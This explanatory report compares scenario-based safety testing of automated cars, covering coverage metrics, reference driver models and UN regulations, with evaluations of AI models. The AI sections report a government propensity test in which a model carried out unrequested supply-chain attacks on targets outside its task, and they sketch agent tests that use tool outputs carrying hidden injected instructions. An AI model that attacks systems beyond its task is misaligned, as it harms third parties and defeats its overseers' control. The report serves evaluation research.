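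The regulation's track tests fall into six groups: lane keeping, blocked lanes, following another vehicle, cut-ins, cut-outs and the sensors' field of view. They leave most of the parameter values open. The technical service selects these values in coordination with the manufacturer, which declares the system's limits. Other engineers had already turned the test descriptions into 15 scenarios that a simulator can run, but with only one set of values for each. Tenbrock and colleagues, from the research company fka and RWTH Aachen University, wanted to base the values on how people drive.

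### What motorway recordings contain

The team used highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic at six motorway sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Drivers do not notice a drone, but they may behave differently near a test car covered in sensors. The 16 hours of recordings show about 110,000 vehicles driving a combined 44,500 km. A person who drives 12,000 km a year would cover that distance in less than four years.

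Software treated each vehicle in turn as if it were the automated car and searched for moments when another vehicle cut in or the vehicle ahead braked. The team kept only events in which that car was travelling at 70 km/h or less, because the regulation originally capped speed at 60 km/h. They counted braking only above 2 m/s², to exclude ordinary speed adjustments. They also dropped events that began or ended out of view. This left 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of braking.

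The vehicle ahead slowed at 3.3 m/s² in the hardest of the 38 braking cases and at more than 2.5 m/s² in very few of them, while the regulation's tests specify 6 m/s². The full recordings contained braking harder than that, but the speed filter removed much of it. Even before filtering, the recordings contained no vehicle that braked to a standstill, no crossing pedestrians, no accidents and hardly any stationary vehicles blocking a lane. They were more useful for cut-ins, eight of which began less than 5 metres ahead of the car.

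A test programme that took its values only from this data would have missed the hard braking that the regulation requires. The speed filter partly explains the gap, since most of the traffic travelled at 100 to 130 km/h. Now that the regulation allows 130 km/h, the same recordings should supply many more relevant events. The missing accidents are harder to find in any recording of ordinary traffic because they are rare. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, scenario parameters should therefore not be limited to values already in databases.

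Scenarios also lose detail when engineers reduce them to a few parameters. Tenbrock and colleagues modelled each braking case as a smooth curve and compared the simulated speed of the vehicle ahead with its recorded speed. The typical difference was about 4.5 km/h, and larger when a driver had braked in steps. For the cut-ins, the simulated path differed from the real one by about 40 cm on average, and the simulated lane changes tended to be slightly gentler than the real ones.

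### How simplification changes the result

Small differences in a vehicle's path matter if they change whether the automated car passes the test. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), de Gelder and Op den Camp of the Dutch research organisation TNO measured how often this happens. They also started from highD and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of braking. For each event, they ran one simulation that followed the recorded movements and others in which a few parameters described those movements. They used four driver models in turn in place of the automated system.

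The recorded events included no near-collisions and would have produced no failures, so the researchers reran each event ten times with the simulated driver following at time gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2. This gave them enough failures to study, although a real driver might have moved differently with another car so close.

They compared the results on three criteria: whether the cars collided, whether the time to collision fell below one second, and how hard the car would have needed to brake. A simplified test is useful if it fails when the recorded one fails and passes when the recorded one passes. Recall is the share of the failures in the recorded versions that also occurred in the simplified ones. Precision is the share of the failures in the simplified versions that also occurred in the recorded ones. The researchers combined them in the F1 score:

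F1 = 2 × (recall × precision) / (recall + precision)

Suppose the recorded versions fail 100 times, and the simplified versions reproduce 60 of those failures and add 20 that the recorded versions don't have. Recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. An F1 of 1 would mean complete agreement.

The regulation's description of a cut-in assumes the other car keeps a constant speed. Adding the car's average acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to the recorded ones. Leaving out its sideways speed, so that it changes lanes instantly, generally made the results less accurate, because the simulated driver had less time to react and failed tests it passed in the recorded version.

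The braking results are more worrying for a regulator. When the researchers assumed, as the regulation does, that the vehicle ahead slows at a steady rate, the simulated driver passed many tests that it failed when the vehicle ahead braked as it had in the recording. A description using five abstract parameters that an algorithm extracted from the recorded movements worked best in every braking case. The regulation-style description agreed perfectly with the recordings for one driver model on two of the criteria, but that model failed 4,819 of 4,820 runs on each, so almost any version of the test would have agreed.

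Adding parameters to a scenario description makes it harder to fill the ranges with tests and to estimate how often each combination occurs on the road. De Gelder and Op den Camp think a simpler description may sometimes be preferable, even if it reproduces fewer of the recorded results. They recommend requiring manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters. Their results came from simulated drivers, so the best set of parameters for a real automated system could be different. But they still show that a manufacturer could improve its test results by choosing different parameters, without changing the car.

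### From a list of tests to a documented method

Three scenarios cover much of motorway driving, but UN Regulation No. 185 also applies to city streets. Any list of city scenarios short enough to run would be too short to be convincing.

*Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM), identifies two competing aims in European and UN work: to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations and to establish a limited number of "essential" scenarios. A short list gives every manufacturer the same test, but a manufacturer can tune its system to that list.

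Another French report, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, finds the existing lists insufficient. The scenarios in the Commission's regulation mostly involve two road users, the automated vehicle and the one that might cause a collision. The report adds vehicles that hide other road users or block the automated vehicle's intended manoeuvre. For example, if a parked van hides a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, the scenario tests whether the automated vehicle slows down for a danger it cannot yet see.

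The Commission's regulation includes a minimum set of scenarios for manufacturers to use where these fall within the vehicle's ODD, and manufacturers are expected to generate others. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, automated driving is so complex that manufacturers must supplement the tests with documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

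Regulation No. 185 relies more on the manufacturer's method. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main paragraphs in its post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. They require the manufacturer to describe how it identifies and generates scenarios and how it selects which ones to test. The scenarios must include nominal situations (ordinary driving), critical ones (where the system has to act promptly to avoid or soften a crash) and failures, such as a broken sensor. They must also include situations in which the vehicle has to stop or hand over control.

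The manufacturer has to use three kinds of method:

- Data-driven methods take scenarios from recorded traffic, as Tenbrock and colleagues did. They produce realistic events but miss whatever the recordings miss.
- Knowledge-driven methods start from what experts know about roads and accidents. An expert can add an emergency stop that no drone has filmed, but may also invent events that never happen.
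- Stochastic methods draw parameter values at random. They can find dangerous combinations that nobody thought of, but only within the ranges that engineers have set.

Each method can fill some of the gaps the others leave. A team could take cut-ins from recordings, add hard braking because experts know it happens, and then vary the speeds and distances at random.

The manufacturer must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge whether it has covered the ODD reasonably well. Authorities assess the combined results of simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, so a track test of hard braking can fill a gap in the road data. A robust safety case needs test evidence that reasonably covers foreseeable conditions, including some at and beyond the boundaries of the ODD.

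Foretellix has an interest in presenting these rules as strict, and its summary goes further than the passages it quotes. It claims that miles driven are "not evidence" under the regulation, but none of those passages excludes road mileage, and driving on real roads is one of the three types of testing that authorities assess together. The passages require a coverage target but do not set one, and Foretellix acknowledges that targets will vary between manufacturers and ODDs.

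Authorities will have to judge each manufacturer's choice, but the guidance for doing so is not yet final. The draft goes to a vote in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), about two months after the regulation is due to take effect. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national rules build on the UN text with "additional and more detailed provisions", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records.

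Assessors can also choose some tests themselves. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on these confirmatory tests. An assessor may base them on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation if the manufacturer's tools can handle them. A manufacturer that does not know which tests the assessor will choose has less reason to prepare only for its own list.

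### What a coverage figure measures

Coverage is the number of situations the tests include divided by the number they should include. The result depends on how engineers split up the ODD. For example, they might split a motorway system's conditions into four speed bands, three levels of rain, three road widths (two, three or four lanes) and two light conditions, which makes 72 combinations. If the tests include 60 of them, coverage is 83 per cent.

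Testing every combination becomes impractical as the list of conditions grows, so software testers often aim to include every pair of values. At least one test would have to combine night with moderate rain, and at least one would have to combine night with a four-lane road, but no test would need to combine all three. For this motorway, 12 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair. They cover 100 per cent of the pairs but only 17 per cent of the full combinations. If the cameras fail only at high speed, at night and in moderate rain, those tests may miss the problem. Two manufacturers could report the same percentage for very different amounts of testing, so an authority needs to know what each one counted.

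A second kind of gap arises earlier, when engineers collect scenarios from driving data. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed metrics for whether the collected scenarios cover all the relevant parts of the ODD, and for whether the software has found everything relevant in the recordings. A search for cut-ins and braking in the Cologne recordings might find every example of both and still miss a car drifting out of its lane. Better software would fix that, whereas a lack of snow in the recordings would require more data.

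An annex to Regulation No. 185, as Foretellix quotes it, allows manufacturers to measure coverage both of the scenarios and of the driving skills that the system showed during the tests. For example, a vehicle might drive through a thousand simulated junctions and never need to give way to an ambulance. An international standard for test scenarios, sold as BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, likewise separates coverage of the requirements from coverage of the operating conditions, and lists frequency, criticality and complexity as criteria for evaluating test cases. Testers can weight scenarios by exposure, so that a rare combination of conditions counts for less than a common one.

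All of these measures need a denominator. Engineers may disagree about how finely to divide the speed range or whether to count pairs, but they can write down the range for others to check.

### Scenarios from threat models

Developers of AI models usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how the AI would help them and what the damage would be. For cyberattacks, it might describe a criminal with moderate skills using an AI model to take over a company's network. A threat model is the AI counterpart of a functional scenario. Evaluators then build a simulated network with specific computers and weaknesses, give the AI model tools and a budget, and measure how far it gets.

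The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs. The runs differed because a model's output varies even from the same starting position. In vehicle terms, the institute ran one concrete scenario ten times, so the result shows how reliably the model can take over this network but not how it would do on others.

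A logical scenario for the same attack would list what could vary, such as the number of computers, how recently the company had updated its software, whether staff were watching for intruders, and how much computing time the attacker could use. Some of these have a natural scale, such as the number of computers, but others do not, such as the skill of the company's security staff. Testers could still build a dozen networks that differ in these respects, although a realistic network takes far more work to build than a simulated motorway with different speeds.

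One scenario can still be enough for a capability evaluation. Three complete runs are enough to find out whether a model can carry out a long attack without human help. To show that its model cannot carry out such attacks, a company needs to test many networks, because the model may fail on one and succeed on the next. Coverage therefore matters most when a developer uses low scores to argue that a model is safe. A car manufacturer is always in a similar position, because it has to show that its system causes no preventable collisions anywhere in its ODD, and a single one would refute that claim.

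The institute's simulated supply-chain test was a propensity evaluation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through a supplier or software they trust. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported in September that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

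The comparison between the two models is easier to interpret than either percentage. Both faced the same kind of situation, and the newer model carried out the attack more than four times as often. The figure of 29.2 per cent depends on how easy the institute made the attack and how clearly the instructions ruled it out. A tester could probably raise or lower it considerably by changing those details, as de Gelder and Op den Camp did for cars by changing how they described the vehicle ahead. OpenAI's classifiers for cyberattacks were also switched off, so the result describes the model without one of its safeguards. Vehicle testers would treat the safeguards as a parameter and run the scenario with them on and off.

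### Scenarios written by other models

A simulated network takes experts a long time to build. Developers increasingly use language models to write tests of behaviour in conversation. Anthropic has released two free tools that do this, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025.

With Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction to test, for example, whether a model will help a manager hide a safety problem. A second model, the auditor, invents the company and the manager, writes the messages, and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of troubling behaviour, such as deception. Anthropic launched Petri with 111 such instructions and ran them on 14 models.

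Bloom starts from a single behaviour that the researcher wants to measure, such as encouraging a user's delusions. It defines what counts as an example, generates scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, runs them with the tested model and scores the results. Because the scenarios are new each time, developers cannot train a model to pass a fixed list. New scenarios also make it harder to tell whether a difference between two runs comes from the model or from the scenarios, so researchers need enough of them for the variation to average out.

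A researcher's instruction to Petri corresponds to a functional scenario, and each transcript to a concrete one, but there is no logical scenario between them. Nobody lists parameters such as the manager's seniority, the seriousness of the safety problem and the pressure the manager applies, or sets a range for each. The auditor makes these choices as it goes, so the researcher ends up with a hundred conversations and no record of which situations they were supposed to represent.

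A generator of this kind resembles the stochastic methods for vehicles, except that an engineer who draws speeds at random knows the range and the probability of each value. A language model draws from whatever it learned about offices and managers. If it usually produces an American company and a polite manager, a thousand conversations will mostly be variations on that setting. Researchers can reduce this repetition by telling the auditor to vary the country, the industry and the manager's tone, and then counting how many of each they received, which is a first step towards writing a logical scenario.

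Developers could add a data-driven method by drawing test scenarios from real user conversations, with names and private details removed. The conversations would show which requests people actually make. They would have the same weakness as the Cologne recordings, because serious misuse is rare in ordinary conversations. A new product would also have no conversations to draw on.

### Why coverage needs a space that testers can list

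A motorway offers an infinite number of concrete scenarios, but engineers can still measure how much of that range they have tested because every parameter has limits and nearby values usually produce similar results. If a car handles a cut-in at 50 and at 60 km/h, it will probably handle one at 55. The number of possible inputs therefore does not explain why coverage is harder to measure for AI models.

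Text has no scale comparable to speed. Requests can have opposite meanings when they differ by one word, or the same meaning when they share none. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language, or refuse it on its own but answer it as part of a story. Testing two forms of a request therefore reveals less about a third form than testing a vehicle at two speeds reveals about a third speed.

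A car's cameras also produce vast and disorderly input. Vehicle engineers cover events on the road, such as a cut-in in the rain, rather than every possible image, and accept that some images of a covered event will cause trouble. AI testers could likewise list the situations in which people use a model and let the exact wording vary.

The situations a general-purpose model may face have no agreed limits, because customers decide how to use it. People who want to misuse a model also look for situations that testers missed. Other drivers are sometimes reckless, but few search for the exact speed and distance at which an automated car fails. A gap in testing that affects one request in a million can matter a great deal if an attacker finds it and tells others.

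### What AI testers can still count

Coverage becomes measurable again when developers limit the product. For the mole checker sold only to clinics, testers could divide the conditions into three levels of lighting, three distances from the skin, six skin types and four age groups. That makes 216 combinations, and testers can check how many of them the test pictures include. If there are no pictures of the darkest skin type in patients over 70, for example, the developer knows what to collect next.

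Testers can measure coverage for an AI agent by counting its tools and the conditions in which it uses them. The three situation types in Regulation No. 185 work well as these conditions. In a nominal test, the tool works normally. In a critical test, it returns a document in which an outsider has hidden instructions for the agent. In a failure test, it stops working halfway through the task. An agent with ten tools needs at least 30 tests to include each tool in each condition, and 405 to include every pair of tools in every combination of conditions. This measures whether testers have tried everything the agent can operate, but not whether they have covered the tasks users will give it.

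A threat model can also serve as a list of what to test. If experts break an attack into stages, evaluators can record which stages they have tested and with how many different setups. The developer can then report, for example, that it has tested four of six stages, which is more informative than a single overall score. This fraction overstates coverage if the experts missed a stage. Developers can similarly count how many of their published rules for a model's behaviour have at least one test, just as vehicle testers check that every requirement has one.

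Testers can also estimate how much they have yet to find with a generator by tracking how often new kinds of failure appear. Tenbrock and colleagues planned to collect more traffic data until they could show that it was saturated, meaning that further recordings no longer changed their findings. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a simple estimate. Suppose a tool such as Petri produces 1,000 conversations, each with at most one failure, and researchers sort the failures into 40 kinds, 10 of which they saw only once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is about 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent.

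The estimate applies only to conversations from the same generator with the same instructions. If the auditor never invents a user who writes in Swahili, the estimate doesn't cover the model's behaviour in Swahili. Testers can partly check for such gaps by running a second generator that uses a different model, or by asking people outside the company to try to make the model misbehave. If the outsiders quickly find types of failure that the first generator never produced, more remained to be found than the 1 per cent estimate suggested.

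## The human driver as the pass criterion

Choosing the scenarios does not settle which collisions an automated car may have, because some are unavoidable. If a slow lorry swerves into the lane two metres ahead of a car doing 100 km/h, neither a person nor a computer can brake in time. Vehicle regulators needed a rule for which crashes count against a system, and they based it on human driving.

### Preventable and unpreventable collisions

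The United Nations text of Regulation No. 157 bans foreseeable and preventable collisions and also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable. Testers simulate how the competent and careful reference driver would handle a scenario, such as another car cutting in. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the scenario counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid the collision too. Otherwise, the scenario counts as unpreventable.

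That label does not fully exempt the system. Under the annex, automated systems are expected to avoid some collisions that a human could not, and the main rule requires a system to do so when it can do so safely.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers use a model of a human driver to assess an automated system. They run the driver model through concrete scenarios drawn from the foreseeable parameter ranges to find where in those ranges it copes and where it crashes. They then run the automated system through the same scenarios and check whether it avoids more collisions than the driver model or causes extra ones.

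Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising a risk in time and "competent" to mean handling the vehicle well once the risk is there. A reference driver who notices danger late sets too low a standard, while one who is too careful brakes so readily that a car built to match would obstruct traffic. To measure competence, they prefer data from skilled drivers in emergencies, because everyday driving rarely calls for a driver's full ability. Researchers can collect such data on a test track, but nobody has comparable records for most of what a general-purpose AI model does.

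The annex to Regulation No. 157 contains two driver models that testers may use as guidance, but it does not specify which one takes precedence when they give different results.

### The Japanese model

The regulation calls one of them "Performance model 1". Wang and colleagues call it the Japanese model and report that its parameters came from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. The simulated driver can brake but not steer. In a cut-in, the driver goes through these steps:

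1. The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its own lane. Cars wander this much in normal driving.
2. Once the other car leaves this wandering zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver's car begins to slow.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

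The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in at a steady 20 km/h. The gap closes at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. To avoid a collision, the simulated driver has to slow to 20 km/h before the gap reaches zero.

| Step | Time | Gap used up | Closing speed at the end |
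|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.4 m | 40 km/h |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 8.3 m | 40 km/h |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 6.2 m | 32 km/h |
| Full braking | 1.2 s | 5.1 m | 0 km/h |
| Total | about 2.9 s | about 24 m | |

The driver therefore needs a gap of about 24 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone. More than half of that gap closes before the brakes take effect. The 2-second condition does not affect this result, because the time to collision has fallen to 1.8 seconds by the end of the perception step.

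For any closing speed v, in metres per second, the steps add up to

d = 1.45v + v²/15.2 − 0.11

The 1.45 seconds are the sum of the perception time, the delay and half of the 0.6 seconds in which braking builds up. The last term is a small correction, because the driver loses some speed during the build-up.

If the gap is 20 m instead of 24 m, the simulated driver hits the other car at just under 30 km/h, and the scenario counts as unpreventable. The cut-in from the previous section, at 60 and 40 km/h, requires a gap of only 10 m. It is therefore comfortably preventable at 15 m, while the harder version, at 10 m, is almost exactly on the boundary. The required gap depends only on the difference in speed. A car doing 130 km/h needs about 33 m when a lorry doing 80 km/h pulls out in front of it.

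The model treats the other two scenarios similarly. In a cut-out, the driver's 0.4 seconds start when the vehicle ahead leaves its wandering zone. In the regulation's simulations, at speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver following 2 seconds behind can stop for the stationary vehicle this reveals. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds start only once its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². In the 38 cases of braking that Tenbrock and colleagues found in the Cologne recordings, the vehicle ahead never braked that hard, so the modelled driver would not have begun to react in any of them.

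With a 2-second gap, the reference driver can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at up to 1 g. The regulation's minimum gap at 60 km/h is shorter, at 1.6 seconds or 26.7 m. At that gap the driver needs about 42 m to stop, but a car ahead braking at 1 g stops in 14 m, leaving only 41 m, so the driver would just hit it. The binding main body of the regulation is stricter than the reference driver here, because it requires the automated car to avoid a collision with a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can.

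### The regulation's own formula

The main body also sets a numerical test for cut-ins that involves no simulated driver. It applies at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

A car braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to remove a closing speed of v m/s. Dividing that distance by v gives a time of v/12 seconds, and the threshold adds 0.35 seconds for the system to react. With the cars at 60 and 20 km/h, the threshold is 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 m. The other car must also keep a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

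The 14.2 m and 24.1 m gaps are measured at different moments, so they are not directly comparable. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and a 1.9 m wide car moves sideways at 1 m/s, it takes 0.725 seconds to get from the edge of its wandering zone to 0.3 m over the line, and the gap shrinks by 8.1 m in that time. The Japanese model's 24.1 m then becomes 16.1 m, about 2 m more than the formula's 14.2 m, so the formula is stricter.

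Which method is the harder test depends on how quickly the other car moves across. At 1.5 m/s sideways, the simulated driver in the Japanese model needs a gap of 18.8 m at the formula's measuring point, 4.6 m more than the formula allows. At 0.5 m/s, the simulated driver starts braking before the other car's wheel reaches that point and can cope with a gap of about 8 m. The two methods are equally hard at roughly 0.8 m/s.

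De Gelder and Op den Camp also turned the formula into a driver model, which does nothing until the time to collision drops below the threshold and then brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. In their simulations, it avoided crashes only narrowly much more often than the Japanese model did, with the time to collision falling below one second or the car coming close to needing its full braking power. The formula was written to mark the point beyond which a collision is inexcusable, so a driver who relies on it brakes later than a careful driver would.

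They also describe the Japanese model differently, with a 0.6-second delay starting when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and brief, very light deceleration as the driver lifts off the accelerator. Two laboratories could therefore test a car against nominally the same reference driver and disagree about some scenarios near the boundary.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The regulation's other reference driver, "Performance model 2", is the Fuzzy Safety Model. It represents a driver who anticipates risk and brakes in proportion to it. The model uses fuzzy logic to score risk between 0 and 1 instead of applying a yes-or-no threshold.

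The driver first checks sideways movement. If the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the driver's lane, the driver compares two times and sees a risk when

sideways distance / sideways speed < (gap + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s

The left side is the time the other car needs to reach the driver's path, and the right side is the time the driver needs to get completely past that car, plus a tenth of a second. In the example, with both cars 4.5 m long and a gap of 24 m, the other car needs 1.6 seconds and the driver about 3 seconds. The check therefore finds a risk as soon as the other car begins to move across, while it is still inside the wandering zone that the Japanese model ignores.

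The driver then calculates two scores from the gap. The proactive score assumes that the other car might suddenly brake to a standstill at 7 m/s². It is 1 when the driver could not stop behind that car even by braking at the maximum of 6 m/s², and 0 when comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough with a few metres to spare. With the driver at 60 km/h and the other car at 20 km/h, the score begins to rise when the gap shrinks to 49 m and reaches 1 at 35 m. The driver multiplies this score by 4 m/s² to decide how hard to brake, which gives about 2 m/s² at 42 m.

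The critical score is calculated as if the other car keeps its speed. It begins to rise at 24 m and reaches 1 at 19 m. Once it is above zero, it replaces the proactive score and raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s². At 21 m, the driver would brake at about 5 m/s².

Braking starts 0.75 seconds after the driver identifies the risk and builds up at the same rate as in the Japanese model. If it builds up to 6 m/s², the gap in the example shrinks by 8.3 m during the delay, 5.0 m while braking builds up and 7.8 m at full braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of 21.2 m when the other car first moves sideways, which shrinks to 17 m by the time that car leaves its wandering zone 0.375 seconds later. The fuzzy driver brakes less hard than the Japanese one but can manage with 7 m less because it starts earlier.

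| Method | Smallest gap as the other car leaves its wandering zone | Smallest gap when its wheel is 0.3 m over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | 24.1 m | 16.1 m |
| Time-to-collision formula | 22.2 m | 14.2 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 17.0 m | 9.1 m |

A cut-in with a gap of 20 m at the edge of the wandering zone is therefore preventable under the Fuzzy Safety Model but not under the Japanese model. These figures apply only to a sideways speed of 1 m/s and the assumed widths, but the two models differ by too much for rounding to be the cause. Both models describe a "competent and careful" human driver, and the regulation does not specify which model's result counts.

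### Testing the models on real near-crashes

The two models could disagree and still both fall within the range of what good drivers do. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared them with human drivers, using data from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove for up to two years with cameras and radar in their cars. The study had flagged 685 cut-ins as safety-critical, and an earlier project had selected 51 of them for detailed work. Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of the 51 well enough to use. In all 38, the human driver avoided a crash by braking suddenly.

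For each event, the researchers marked the other car's position frame by frame in the video and reconstructed both vehicles' movements. They then removed the human driver's reaction by keeping the simulated car at a constant speed from the moment the real driver had begun to brake until the driver model triggered braking. The other car always followed its recorded path.

They also ran each event with no reaction. This led to 24 crashes, so in the other 14 events the cars would have missed each other anyway.

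In the 34 events in which it reacted, the Japanese model braked a median of half a second later than the human, and it braked later in 27 of them. It did not brake in the other four events, without consequences. It crashed in three events in which the human had not, or 13 per cent of the 24 in which someone had to act. With so few events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 32 per cent, but a competent and careful driver should not have crashed in any of them.

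In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model reacts to the car's position in its lane and then waits a fixed 1.15 seconds, however urgent the situation. In that time, a car moving across at 0.5 m/s covers about 0.6 m, while one moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.7 m, or half a lane. The human drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63 per cent of events, compared with 35 per cent for the Japanese model.

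The Fuzzy Safety Model reacted in all 38 events and had no crashes. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of them, by 0.7 seconds at the median and by more than 2 seconds in five. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Japanese model is neither competent nor careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be too careful.

The sample contained only events in which the human driver had avoided a crash, so a model could equal the drivers on crash count but never beat them. The original data included only three crashes among the 685 events, so leaving them out probably changed little, but it means the study did not cover accidents that a better driver would have prevented.

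The timing results depend on who the drivers were. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and the study had found most events by looking for harsh braking, which careful drivers need less often. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were average or slightly worse. If so, a competent and careful model should brake earlier than they did, which makes the Japanese model's late braking look worse and the Fuzzy Safety Model's early braking look better. The project also left out events in which the driver had steered to avoid the other car, because neither model can steer, and it did not examine cut-outs or braking vehicles.

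### The case for anticipation

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the Fuzzy Safety Model and defend it, but not the Japanese model, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They argue that the original regulation assumed a driver who either does nothing or brakes fully once danger is obvious, whereas good drivers slow down gently when a situation starts to look risky, so that no emergency develops. The researchers compared the regulation's two original driver models with their own and one from industry, and found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable. The Fuzzy Safety Model also did best at classifying scenarios from real traffic data. The study led to the model's inclusion in the amended regulation.

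The researchers were judging their own proposal, and they used the Cologne recordings. Olleja and colleagues point out that these recordings show only everyday driving. The same study found that the Fuzzy Safety Model braked for neighbouring cars that never crossed the lane line.

Both teams think the Japanese model is too passive, but they disagree about whether early braking is a fault. That depends partly on what the model is for. An automated vehicle that braked whenever a car in the next lane drifted slightly would annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. The reference driver, however, is used only to judge whether a collision was preventable, and if the other car stays in its lane there is no collision to classify.

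Early braking matters when a neighbouring car drifts a little, seems to settle and then suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy driver slows at the first drift and avoids the crash, so the scenario counts as preventable. A careful human might have ignored the drift and then been unable to avoid the crash, so the automated car would have to outperform the human named in the rule. Some regulators might welcome this, since a computer can watch every neighbouring car at once and is not bound by a person's reaction time. The Japanese model's error is harder to accept, because it can pass a system that crashes where an ordinary driver would not.

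Olleja and colleagues suggest giving the models a measure of urgency, such as the time until the other car enters the driver's path. They also point to a model from the robotaxi company Waymo, in which an attentive driver responds when traffic no longer matches expectations. They argue that any new model should be tested on near-crashes and crashes before it goes into a regulation, and that validators should check when it brakes as well as whether it crashes. They leave open whether regulations should contain such models at all.

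### The 2026 guidance

Regulation No. 185 keeps the human standard but prescribes neither a driver model nor a numerical threshold. According to Sidley's account of the global version, a system that cannot avoid a collision must aim to reduce its severity.

A British proposal of 31 May 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, set out how the draft guidance should explain the standard. Manufacturers would take account of national differences, and could use either a reference driver, as in Regulation No. 157, or a "behaviour-based" approach. The later text, also on GlobalAutoRegs, calls the competent and careful driver a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. It does not rank the approaches, lets manufacturers combine them, and says the choice may depend on the system's safety concept and the claims in its safety case. Data about a population of drivers would need to be suitably selected,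 processed and interpreted. For example, a manufacturer that simply averaged the reactions of the young American volunteers would base its benchmark on people who had just had a near-crash.

This caution is defensible. Regulation No. 157 needed models for three motorway scenarios, and at least one of them represented a careful driver poorly. City traffic would need many more models, to cover pedestrians between parked cars, cyclists, and junctions where drivers give way by eye contact. Any mistakes in a prescribed model would also have stayed in law until the next amendment.

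An authority has to assess the reference driver as well as the car. A manufacturer that chose the Japanese model could class the 20 m cut-in as unpreventable, while a competitor that chose the Fuzzy Safety Model would have to avoid it. Under the draft, neither choice is wrong in itself. The guidance explains the requirements but, according to the May draft on GlobalAutoRegs, adds no obligations, so it could not force a manufacturer to validate its reference driver against near-crashes. An authority can still ask for this evidence when it reviews the safety case.

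National differences will make the review harder. The countries that accept each other's approvals under the 1958 treaty include Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Thailand. People follow each other more closely and change lanes more abruptly in some places than in others. An authority that accepts a reference driver calibrated on German motorways may therefore be accepting it for countries where a careful driver expects other cars to cut in at half the distance.

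## What could serve as the pass criterion for a general-purpose AI model

A dangerous-capability test reverses the pass criterion of a driving test, because a model passes if it lacks the ability being tested. An automated car passes a staged cut-in by avoiding the collision, but a model told to break into a simulated network passes if it fails to get in. A model that gets in may still be sold if its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. The comparison with people is also reversed, since a car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful driver, while a model should be less capable than a skilled attacker or weapons scientist.

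### What the reversal changes

Mistakes in the test have opposite effects in the two fields. A test that is too hard fails a good car but passes a dangerous model. An unexplained failure halfway through a run likewise counts against a car and in favour of a model.

Better cars are also easier to approve, whereas better AI models are harder to clear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the limitations of the company's models had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, even without safeguards. For cyberattacks, that argument no longer held in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical abilities in its model Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways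 to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

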